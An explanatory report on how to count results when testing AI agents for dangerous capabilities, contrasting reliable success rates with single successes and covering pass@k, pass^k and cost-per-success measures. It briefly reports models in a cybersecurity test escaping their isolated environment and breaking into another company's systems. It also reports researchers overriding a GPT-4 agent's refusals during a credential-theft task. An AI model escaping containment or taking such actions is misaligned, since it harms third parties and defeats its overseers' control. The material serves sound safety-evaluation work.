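# Reliable success or a single success: what to count when testing AI agents for dangerous capabilities

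## The two things a test of an AI agent can count

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could bring about serious harm, such as by breaking into a company's network, helping someone build a weapon or copying itself onto new computers. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test them too. The results inform decisions such as whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and with what guardrails, what to tell other developers and governments, and how strongly to secure it (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*).

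Much of the testing for dangerous capabilities now concerns AI agents, systems that work through long tasks in many steps with little human help. An agent may take over a test network in one attempt and make no progress in the next, even if the agent and the network are unchanged. The evaluator can then report how often the agent succeeds, or that it has succeeded at least once. People describe both findings by saying that the agent "can" do the task, but the two may lead to opposite decisions about the same agent.

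The practice dates from 2023. By that spring ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to spread to new computers, before either model was widely released. Shevlane and colleagues made the general case for testing models for dangerous capabilities in May, and in July *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) urged developers to look for such capabilities during training and immediately after it. World leaders discussed AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The Bletchley meeting also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how its tests grew from questions in a chat window to self-contained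 hacking puzzles and then to simulated attacks of many steps.

### Agents and runs

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act in several steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe a typical design in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The software, called a scaffold, sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then its next action. The scaffold carries out that action on a computer and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats.

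A test result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds on the same 500 programming problems. The model solved 63.5% of them in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features.

A run is one attempt by an agent at a test task, from the starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget. Kinniment and colleagues ended a run when the agent returned an answer or was clearly stuck, for instance in a loop. *RoboARCade* (2026), a set of tests in which agents control simulated robots, also limits simulation steps and clock time.

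Every test needs a success condition, a rule for which results of a run count as success. A report that the agent succeeded means little to a reader who does not know this condition. In one *RoboARCade* task, the agent has to prepare a laboratory machine, and a program then checks the simulator to see whether the plate is precisely in place, the lid closed, the latch secure and the knob turned. Kinniment and colleagues instead used human judges with written criteria. When the task was to list the day's ten most read BBC articles, a run counted as "partially completed" if the agent gave any correct title from the news homepage.

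### Why identical runs end differently

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software should always pick the most probable token, and Kinniment and colleagues used temperature 0 to make their agents' behaviour easier to reproduce.

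Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness does not eliminate the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination on the 500 problems ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst and best of the ten passes, depending on the combination, and the variation persisted at temperature 0. They point to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way servers group requests and split work across chips. Temperature 0 also lowered one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who uses it to get more consistent results may end up testing a weaker agent.

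An agent's tools and environment also make results vary between runs. A command may time out in one run and finish in the next, and on a live website even the correct answer can change, as it does with the BBC list.

Small differences then grow, because the model computes each step from text that includes everything the agent has already done. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed quite different strategies. In a hacking task, one run might begin by guessing passwords and another by probing the web server, and an hour later the two would have little in common.

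How much this matters depends on the agent and the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports a model that scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) tested a mid-range coding agent five times on each of 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *AgentLens* deliberately used an inconsistent model, so mixed results on half the test points are not typical. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found more consistent results when it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none, and had mixed results on the other two.

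An agent's results seem to vary most between attempts on tasks that are neither easy nor hopeless for it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are likely to be of this difficulty, because AISI and others keep building harder ones as models improve.

### Ability, inclination and threat

A low score can also reflect too little elicitation, which is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools, training and budget so that a test shows the best an agent can do. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step raised its performance significantly. For the same reason, Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a model, because someone could get more out of it with a better scaffold or further training.

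Elicitation sometimes means overriding a refusal. In one run by Kinniment and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent was told to steal a consenting student's login by email. It refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. The researchers replaced each refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan and continued the run, because they wanted to measure the agent's ability separately from its inclination. This inclination is usually called propensity, which means how often an agent does something when nobody has asked it to. *PropensityBench* (2025) distinguishes what models can do from what they would do. When every run opens with an order to attack, the success rate is no evidence of how often the agent would attack unprompted.

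Whether an ability is dangerous depends on the threat model. This is a description of who would cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno says evaluators should name the harmful outcome, the actor, the means the actor already has and the bottleneck the model removes. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment very well hardly brings someone without centrifuges closer to a bomb.

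### Actions, outcomes and episodes

Exploiting a flaw in a web server is a type of action. Control of a network is an outcome, and attackers can reach it in many ways. Computer security has long distinguished between the two. MITRE, an American research organisation, began cataloguing hackers' behaviour in 2013. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* define a "tactic" as the attacker's goal in performing an action, and "techniques" as the ways of reaching that goal. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense counts 17 techniques for obtaining credentials and nine for moving from one machine to another inside a network. An agent that is very bad at one technique may still obtain a password by using another.

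An agent can also perform the action without achieving the intended result. The agent with the phishing task wrote a personalised phishing email, but it had researched a different person of the same name and did not obtain the login. The agents in that study completed only the easiest of their twelve tasks.

An episode is a single occasion on which an agent brought about an outcome, in a test or in the world. (*RoboARCade* uses the word for what this report calls a run, successful or not.) OpenAI disclosed one in July 2026. According to CSIS, models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An account of an episode includes a date, a victim and a sequence of steps, but not the number of times the same thing failed to happen.

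### Three successes in ten runs

Imagine an agent whose task is to take over a small test network. The success condition is control of the administrator's account. The evaluator runs it ten times from the same starting state, with these results:

| What happened in the run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Exploited a flaw in the web server, then took over the network | 2 |
| Logged in with a reused password, then took over the network | 1 |
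| Exploited the flaw but got no further | 5 |
| Never got in | 2 |

The agent exploited the flaw in seven runs out of ten. It took over the network in three runs, one of which relied on a password instead of the flaw. An evaluator who tested only the exploit would overestimate how often the agent could take over the network and would miss the password route.

Take the takeover alone. One candidate measure is reliable capacity, the tendency of an agent to succeed at a type of action across repeated runs under stated conditions. The evaluator estimates it with the success rate, here 3 in 10 for the whole attack, and by this measure the agent fails most of the time. The other candidate is the single success. The network fell at least once, so the agent can take it over, and the seven failures do not undo that. (Researchers also use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k,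 the chance that all k succeed.)

Both measures use the same success condition. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish the criterion for judging a result from the metric that turns those judgements into a number, and warn that practitioners may confuse the two. Two evaluators who use different measures could agree on the result of all ten runs and still disagree about whether the agent "can" take over the network.

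A real test produced the same numbers. AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human 20 hours, and tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it in the spring of 2026. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's result that the model was the first to solve the simulation from start to finish, "in 3 out of its 10 attempts". That result includes both whether the model ever succeeded and how often it did. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, gives only the first. The article adds that the simulated network had no active defenders and no security monitoring.

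A percentage is also ambiguous when it covers many tasks. An agent that scores 30% on a set of ten may solve three of them every time and the rest never, or it may solve each of the ten in about three runs out of ten. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary model that solves nine tasks out of ten on all four attempts. The model has lost capability if it drops to six tasks, still solved on every attempt, and has lost reliability if it can still solve all nine but none of them on all four attempts. Among real agents, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 24 tasks with at least one success in repeated runs, of which only 12 succeeded every time. Running each task once could not have distinguished those 12 from the other 12.

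Suppose the developer of the imaginary intruder has promised to add safeguards once a model can take over a network of this kind. Companies call the level of ability that triggers such a promise a capability threshold. Whether the agent has crossed it depends on the choice of measure. If one success is enough, it has, and the developer must restrict access or delay the release. If the threshold requires success in at least half of all runs, the same agent has not crossed it and goes on sale.

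A developer who counts any success may respond to a fluke by withholding a tool that defenders could use to find holes in their own networks, while one who requires reliability may release an agent that could succeed at a dangerous task if its user kept restarting it after each failure. Whether that user gets a second try depends on the threat model, particularly on whether anyone is watching the network during the first.

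## What it means to be able to do something: luck, skill and reliability

Philosophers were debating what "can" means long before anyone tested an AI agent. In 1975 Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again. Kenny held that the player lacks the ability to hit the bull even though he has hit it. In a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt that he could have holed. One miss does not show that a good golfer is unable to sink short putts.

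Kenny was arguing against the idea that ability is a kind of possibility. Whatever happens must have been possible, so if ability were possibility, anyone who did a thing would be able to do it. The darts player is a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a defender of the idea can respond by choosing a weaker logic of possibility, without the rule that whatever happens is possible.

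Kenny's other example is harder to answer. Someone holding a pack of cards face down can pick, on request, a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other. But the same person cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. Ability differs from possibility here. Under even the weakest standard logic of possibility, if it is possible that the card will be red or black, then it is possible that it will be red or possible that it will be black. Some philosophers, following work by Mark Brown in 1988, have responded that being able to do something requires succeeding reliably across a range of nearby situations, and that a single possible success is not enough.

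An evaluator who concludes from one successful run that an agent can do the task is treating capability as possibility, so Kenny's objection applies.

Austin's golfer is a problem for a different theory, the "conditional analysis", which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the 1910s. According to this theory, people can do whatever they would do if they tried. The golfer tried and missed, so the theory implies that he could not have holed the putt. Its defenders reply that the theory only covers what he was in a position to do at that moment, and that he may still be able to sink such putts in general.

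### Kinds and degrees of ability

This reply relies on a distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve. She loses that specific ability when she is miles from any court and has no racquet, but she keeps the general ability. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, adds that a specific ability also depends on the person's own condition, since someone frozen with nerves cannot sing at that moment.

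General abilities require some consistency. Jaster cites Tony Honoré's example of a typist who claims to type sixty words a minute. The typist means that she normally succeeds when she tries, not that she once managed it by a fluke.

A general ability can still be narrow. Simon Kittle calls an ability "local" if a person can exercise it only in a small range of conditions, as when a tennis player can serve only when there is hardly any wind. An agent that takes over simulated networks with no defenders may have a local ability, which is much narrower than "the agent can take over a network" makes it sound.

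In 2003, Alfred Mele also distinguished simple abilities from intentional ones. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, in the sense that people are able to do whatever they in fact do. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result, which nobody has over a fair die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about how much control is necessary, that control may well come in degrees, and that Matthew Mandelkern has recently disputed whether "able" has this second sense at all. If Mele is right, one successful run always proves a simple ability, but whether it also proves an intentional one depends on how much of the success was due to the agent.

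Jaster treats ability as a matter of degree. One person can do something better than another, or do it more reliably. A forecaster who is right nine times out of ten is better than a colleague who is right half the time. The context determines how much ability someone needs to count as able to do something. Someone who has driven only once or twice may truly say that she can drive when a car needs moving across an empty car park, but that she can't when it needs moving across a crowded city.

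Her theory, which she calls the success view, turns this into a proportion. A person has the ability to do X if they do X in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. In a simplified form that leaves out the weighting of situations:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which the person intends to do X and does it) ÷ (all relevant situations in which the person intends to do X)

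"Modal" here means that the count includes situations that could arise but never do. Jaster separates this rate from the person's track record, the share of actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is only evidence about the modal rate. An evaluator's ten runs are also a track record. Three successes in ten suggest that the chance of success, p, is about 0.3, but it could be higher or lower.

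Jaster writes that one success is rarely enough for an ability. She gives no general figure for how much success is enough, because on her view there isn't one. A company that wants an agent to check its network for security holes every night would probably say that one that succeeds 30% of the time cannot do the job. The company's head of security, thinking about an attacker with the same agent, might say that it can. On Jaster's account both could be right, since they are applying different thresholds.

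### What it is for a language model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the conditional analysis to AI. Roughly, they hold that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Most of their paper is about how to define "tried" precisely without assuming that models have intentions.

They begin with an example of what a test needs. To find out whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, an evaluator needs some vases and a rule for marking his answers. A test of a language model uses "queries", such as pairs of numbers to add, instead of vases, and the marking rule is the success condition.

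The evaluator also has to settle the background conditions, which for Kevin include the lighting and the time he gets with each vase. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the mathematical function that scores each possible next token. They count everything else as background: the program that cuts text into tokens, the temperature, the method of picking a token, the wording of the prompt, hidden instructions, content filters and outside tools. They admit this boundary is largely a convention. If evaluators hold a feature fixed in every test of a model, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex scaffold amounts to a new model. An agent that evaluators always test in one scaffold can therefore be treated as a single system with its own capabilities.

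Harding and Sharadin require any account of capability to have three features. One is that the more reliably a model does X, the stronger the evidence that it can do X. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof or a working attack, but there are very few things it can do.

An account of ability must also separate competence from performance. Kevin does not lose his skill when someone dims the lights, even if he performs worse. Similarly, a better prompt can raise a model's score without changing what the model can do, so a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

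The last requirement is non-coincidence, which means that accidental successes should not count. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised this collection, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. If a user instructs a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin also give two real cases. The language model BERT scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as treating a conclusion as valid if it shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

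Their definition is meant to satisfy all three. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries: when the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, the model succeeds at X. They call being directed at X in this sense "trying", and a model can try and fail.

One proposed test of whether a model is trying is to change the input in two ways. The output should change when the evaluator makes a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model instructed to say 57 fails because it still says 57 after the number changes. UNIFORM fails because its output changes no matter what the evaluator does.

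The whole procedure then runs as follows:

1. Choose what counts as doing X, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Under each set, run every query through the model.
4. Discard the outputs that are not attempts at X, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it can do X. Otherwise it cannot.

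Under step 4, a refusal does not count as a failure. Kinniment and colleagues overrode refusals with the same aim. The step also lets an evaluator throw out inconvenient failures, so it matters that the evaluator chooses the test in advance. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries.

The test for trying suits short answers such as 57, but it needs some adjustment for agents. An agent's runs diverge even when the input stays the same, so an evaluator could not demand identical output. It would make more sense to check whether the agent keeps attacking when someone renames the server, and changes its approach when someone repairs the flaw it was exploiting. Harding and Sharadin present their test as only one possible version, and expect that some cases will require looking at the model's internal workings.

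They leave "reliably" much less precise than "tried", giving no number and saying that the threshold depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation at all. They also mean reliability across different queries. Ten runs against one network are more like handing Kevin the same vase ten times, which would show how consistently he judges that vase but little about how well he spots forgeries.

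Step 5 is easier to satisfy than it looks, because one favourable set of conditions is enough. Those conditions could arguably include a scaffold that restarts the agent after every failure. With enough independent restarts, an agent that takes over a network in three runs out of ten would succeed nearly every time, and could then satisfy a definition that seemed to exclude it. A critic could object that the restarting scaffold is a new system, and that the capability belongs to that system. Harding and Sharadin's remark about complex scaffolds gives this objection some support, but it would be of little help to someone defending the network, who faces the same threat either way.

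Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty of their own. Suppose further training worked so well that a model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever anyone typed. It seems natural to say the training has removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer made the same kind of objection to the conditional analysis of human abilities, using the example of a man whose aversion to red sweets is so strong that he cannot choose one. Harding and Sharadin borrow a possible fix from Mandelkern and two colleagues, which is to require that the model have an available action that would typically lead to X if the model tried it. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

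### A completed task as a lower bound

Harding and Sharadin accept that, in one sense of "can", a model that has just done X can do X. They also accept that this sense may matter when deciding where to use a model, but they deny that it is what evaluators want to know.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) take nearly the opposite view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They write that when a system completes a task, this "conclusively establishes" that it has the capability. The result is a lower bound, since the system may be able to do more. Developers should therefore guard against at least the capabilities that a test has demonstrated.

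They do not think failures set a matching upper bound on what a model can do. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them given several attempts. The 5% had badly understated what someone could get the model to do.

The word "conclusively" is too strong if it means that the agent will succeed again, since Kenny's darts player also succeeded once. Still, pure luck is a poor explanation for most successes in tests of agents. If UNIFORM chose from 100,000 tokens, its chance of typing one particular command of 100 tokens would be 1 in 10 to the power of 500. Completing a 32-step attack once is enough to show that an agent is not like UNIFORM, but not whether it would succeed again in nine runs out of ten or one in a hundred. The agent may have completed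 most of the steps through skill and one or two through luck.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. If a system answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, one can predict a similar score on more questions from the same set, but real-world tasks are not drawn from that set. They add that real-world performance could also be much higher.

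The two papers differ most on memorisation. Suppose an agent breaks into a practice network because its training data included a published solution. For Barnett and Thiergart, the success still shows what the agent can do to that network. Harding and Sharadin would say the agent lacks the general ability to break into networks, but has a more specific ability to do so in settings where it has already seen every network it meets. An agent with only that specific ability could still break into a real server with the same published flaw.

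### Between impossible and capable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, draw the line with numbers. They wanted to know whether training a language model on problems with checkable answers gives it new abilities, and they tested this on invented systems of algebra. Their subject was not dangerous capabilities, but the definition is general. For each problem they consider p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and they compare it with two thresholds:

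| Chance of success in one attempt | What Wang and colleagues call it |
|---|---|
| Below epsilon, about 0.023 | Incapability |
| From epsilon up to delta | A transitional state |
| Delta or above, 0.125 | Capability |

Epsilon comes from a statistical rule of thumb: if 128 attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/128, or about 0.023. Delta comes from a budget of eight attempts, where p = 1/8 gives one expected success. Wang and colleagues treat that level as separating stable capability from lucky guesses.

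That is a modest standard for what they call "reliable solvability". A model exactly at delta fails seven times out of eight on average, and has about a one-in-three chance of failing all eight attempts. If the imaginary agent that takes over its network in three runs out of ten has a true success rate of about 0.3, it passes easily, although many people would call it unreliable.

The model occasionally solves problems that fall between the two thresholds. Wang and colleagues describe these problems as the frontier of the model's learning but don't pursue them, because they are interested in how training moves a problem from the bottom category to the top. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can't ignore them as easily, because an agent that breaks into a network in one run out of twenty falls in this middle category. The attack is clearly possible for such an agent, but any single attempt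 will probably fail.

Small improvements can also move a model from below epsilon to above delta. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right independently with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. This is far below epsilon, so the model counts as "incapable" of the problem even though it can already do every step some of the time. At 0.7 per step, the probability of solving the whole problem is 0.168, which is above delta.

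Both thresholds depend on how many attempts someone makes. Wang and colleagues based delta on eight attempts, but an attacker might be able to make a thousand. By the same reasoning, delta would then be 1/1,000, which is lower than epsilon. A task with p = 0.002 would count as within the model's capability by the new delta and as effectively impossible by the unchanged epsilon. The definition works only if the person testing the model and the person misusing it can make the same number of attempts.

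### The lock with four digits

Someone who doesn't know a lock's four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it in one try. That is well below epsilon, and hardly anyone would say that this person is able to guess the code. If the first guess happened to be right, Kenny would say the same of this person as of the darts player.

If the same person has a free evening and night, they can start at 0000 and work upwards. At five seconds per code, trying all 10,000 takes just under 14 hours, and on average the lock opens after about seven. As long as nothing stops them, they are certain to succeed, so they are able to open the lock.

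The person has not become any better at guessing. Guessing the code is an action they perform with one entry, which almost always fails, but opening the lock is an outcome they can reach by trying every code. Similarly, the person in Kenny's card example can be sure of getting a red or black card but can't choose which. Here, the person can be sure that one of the 10,000 entries will open the lock but can't make any given entry the right one.

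The single entry corresponds to one run of an AI agent, and the night's work corresponds to a campaign, meaning all the attempts one actor makes at the same goal. The comparison is imperfect because someone who works through the codes never repeats a failed one and must eventually reach the right one, whereas an agent may make the same mistake in every run.

Someone who favours reliable capacity can argue that the lock supports their view, because the ability to open it is reliable: trying every code works every time. We know this without seeing it done, so our belief in the ability doesn't rest on a single success. A single success would also be poor evidence of ability. If a stranger types one code, the lock opens and the stranger walks away, an observer has learned almost nothing about whether that person could open another lock. On this view, an evaluator should say whether the claim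 is about a run or a campaign, and then measure how reliably the agent succeeds in that unit.

The best argument for counting a single success is that an evaluator often cannot specify the campaign. Nobody knows in advance how many attempts an attacker will make, how much each will cost, or what better scaffold someone will build next year. A per-run success rate with a threshold of one half would class the person at the lock as harmless. One success at least proves that a route to the outcome exists and that the agent can find it, and the owner of whatever is behind the lock does not care whether skill or luck was responsible. Success can also make later attempts easier. Once the person has found the code, they can write it down and open that lock on the first try from then on, though the code won't help with a lock that has a different one. Similarly, an attacker can save an agent's working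 exploit and use it again.

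## Measuring repeated attempts: success rate, at least one success, success every time

An agent that repeatedly attacks the same network may never get in, but its chance of succeeding at least once can rise quickly with the number of runs.

Let p be the chance that one run succeeds, and suppose that no run affects any other. One run fails with chance 1 − p, and k runs all fail with chance (1 − p)^k, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. This gives two measures:

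pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed

For a single run, the probability of at least one success and the probability of success every time both equal p, the probability that a run succeeds. Evaluators estimate p with the success rate c/n, where c is the number of successes in n runs.

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems, using automatic tests to check each answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time a customer makes it. *τ-bench* associates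 pass@k with discovering solutions and pass^k with reliability and consistency.

The measures can differ widely for the same agent. If the imaginary agent that took over its test network in three runs out of ten has a p of 0.3, the chance that ten runs all fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.028. Its chance of taking over the network at least once in ten runs (pass@10) is therefore about 97%, while its chance of doing so every time (pass^10) is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million.

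| Chance that one run succeeds | Number of runs | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 97% | about 6 in a million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | practically certain | 37% |

An agent with p = 0.01 averages one success per 100 runs, but its chance of at least one success in 100 runs is 63%, because some sets of 100 runs contain two or three successes and others contain none. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, this agent needs 299 runs, whereas the agent with p = 0.3 needs nine.

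Some measures fall between at least one success and success every time. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) proposes G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a stated share of k runs succeed. For the agent with p = 0.3, the chance of five or more successes in ten runs is about 15%. If a developer's capability threshold requires success in half of all runs and each test has ten runs, this agent will appear to meet the threshold in about one test out of seven.

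### Estimating the measures from a few runs

The evaluator doesn't know p and has only the results of the runs. The obvious approach is to put the observed success rate into the formulas. With three successes in ten, this "plug-in" method gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Chen and colleagues showed that the method gives answers that are too low on average, and they proposed a different estimate:

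estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Ten runs contain C(10, 5) = 252 different groups of five. Seven of the runs failed, so C(7, 5) = 21 of the groups contain only failures. The other 231 groups contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 231/252, or about 92%.

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k in the same way, by counting the groups in which every run succeeded:

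estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in ten attempts, every group of five attempts includes a failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is zero. Three of the 45 possible pairs consist only of successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 6.7%, compared with 9% from the plug-in method.

The methods differ because the plug-in method in effect draws runs from the pool and puts each one back before drawing the next. The same failed run can then appear several times in a group of five, even though a real new attempt might have succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the corresponding point about pass^k. The plug-in method overestimates pass^k on average because it can reuse an observed success where a new attempt might have failed.

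For example, the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 75%. An evaluator who tosses the coin twice and uses the plug-in method will estimate this chance as 0% after two tails, 75% after one head and 100% after two heads. One head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the estimates average 62.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points too low. Counting groups changes only the estimate after one head, which becomes 100% because the only pair of tosses contains a head. The average is then exactly 75%.

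An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in a particular test. If the imaginary agent's p is 0.3, its true pass@5 is 83%, so the plug-in method happened to be right and the 92% from counting groups was too high. But over many ten-run tests of this agent, the plug-in estimates would average about 76%, while the estimates from counting groups would average 83%. Ten runs are also too few for either method to give a precise estimate. Counting groups would have given 78% with one fewer success and 98% with one more.

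The choice of method matters less when there are many more runs than k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) gives the example of a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds in 70 of 100 runs. Schmid uses the plug-in formula and gets a pass^3 of 34.3%, while counting groups gives 33.9%.

If k equals the number of runs, there is only one group of k runs to count. As *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, the estimate of pass@k then shows only whether any run succeeded. An evaluator who reports that an agent succeeded at least once in ten runs is therefore reporting an estimated pass@10 of 100%, whether the agent succeeded once or nine times.

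Evaluators often want to know about more attempts than they can run. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that when k is larger than the number of runs, no estimate of pass@k is unbiased, meaning right on average whatever p is. Estimating pass@k in that case requires an assumption. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) assume that the success chances of the tasks in a benchmark follow a flexible curve, fit the curve to the observed results, and use it to calculate pass@k or pass^k for any k. With ten runs per task, this reduced the average error in pass^60 from about 12 percentage points with the plug-in method to about 5. They recommend counting groups whenever there are at least k runs. Their data came from mathematics and science questions, with at least 30 tasks in each set. An evaluator with ten runs on a single simulated network can't use this method,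 because there are no other tasks to fit a curve to.

### What an average hides

Agents with the same average success rate over a set of tasks can differ greatly in pass@k and pass^k. Suppose one agent solves each of ten tasks in 10% of runs, while another always solves one of the tasks and never solves the other nine. Their average success rates are the same:

| Agent | Average success rate | Average pass@10 | Average pass^10 |
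|---|---|---|---|
| Solves each task in 10% of runs | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Always solves one task, never the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Retries help the agent that solves each task some of the time, but not the one that always solves certain tasks and never solves the rest. If the tasks are break-ins at ten kinds of network, a patient attacker would get into most of them with the first agent. The second agent would be more dangerous to anyone who runs the one kind of network it always defeats.

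Milletarì and Kundu therefore recommend calculating pass@k or pass^k separately for each task and then averaging the results. Putting the average success rate of 10% into the formula would give a pass@10 of 65% for both agents, which is badly wrong for the second.

Real tasks can differ just as much in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that one version of Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting the average, about 0.36, into the formula gives a pass@10 of 99%. Calculated separately, pass@10 is nearly 100% for the easiest problem, 84% for the middle one and 5% for the hardest, so the true average is 63%.

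This also explains why retries on a benchmark often help less than the formula for a single task suggests. *Metrics of Agent Ability* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a paper reporting that AlphaCode, a program-writing system, solved over 15% of its problems with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If every problem had the same p and 1,000 independent attempts solved 15% of them, a million attempts would solve practically all. So either many of the problems must have been much harder for the system than others, or its attempts were far from independent.

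Running the same tasks more often also gives no information about tasks outside the suite. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average (the typical size of its error from chance) was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, and 7.3 when they accounted for there being only 20 tasks.

### What a success costs

An attacker may care less about the number of runs than about the bill. With independent runs, the average number needed for one success is 1/p, so

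cost per success = cost of one run / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this formula to compare language models, and sets the cost at infinity when p is zero. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, argues for using the formula in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The basic example in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* is an agent that solves a challenge in 1% of runs at $1 a run. Each success costs $100 on average, which many attackers can afford, even though a 1% success rate sounds harmless.

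The article also gives results for a leading model on two of the company's own challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost of one run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The network challenge has the higher success rate but costs more than four times as much per success. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the cost per success is manageable, even when the chance of success is slim.

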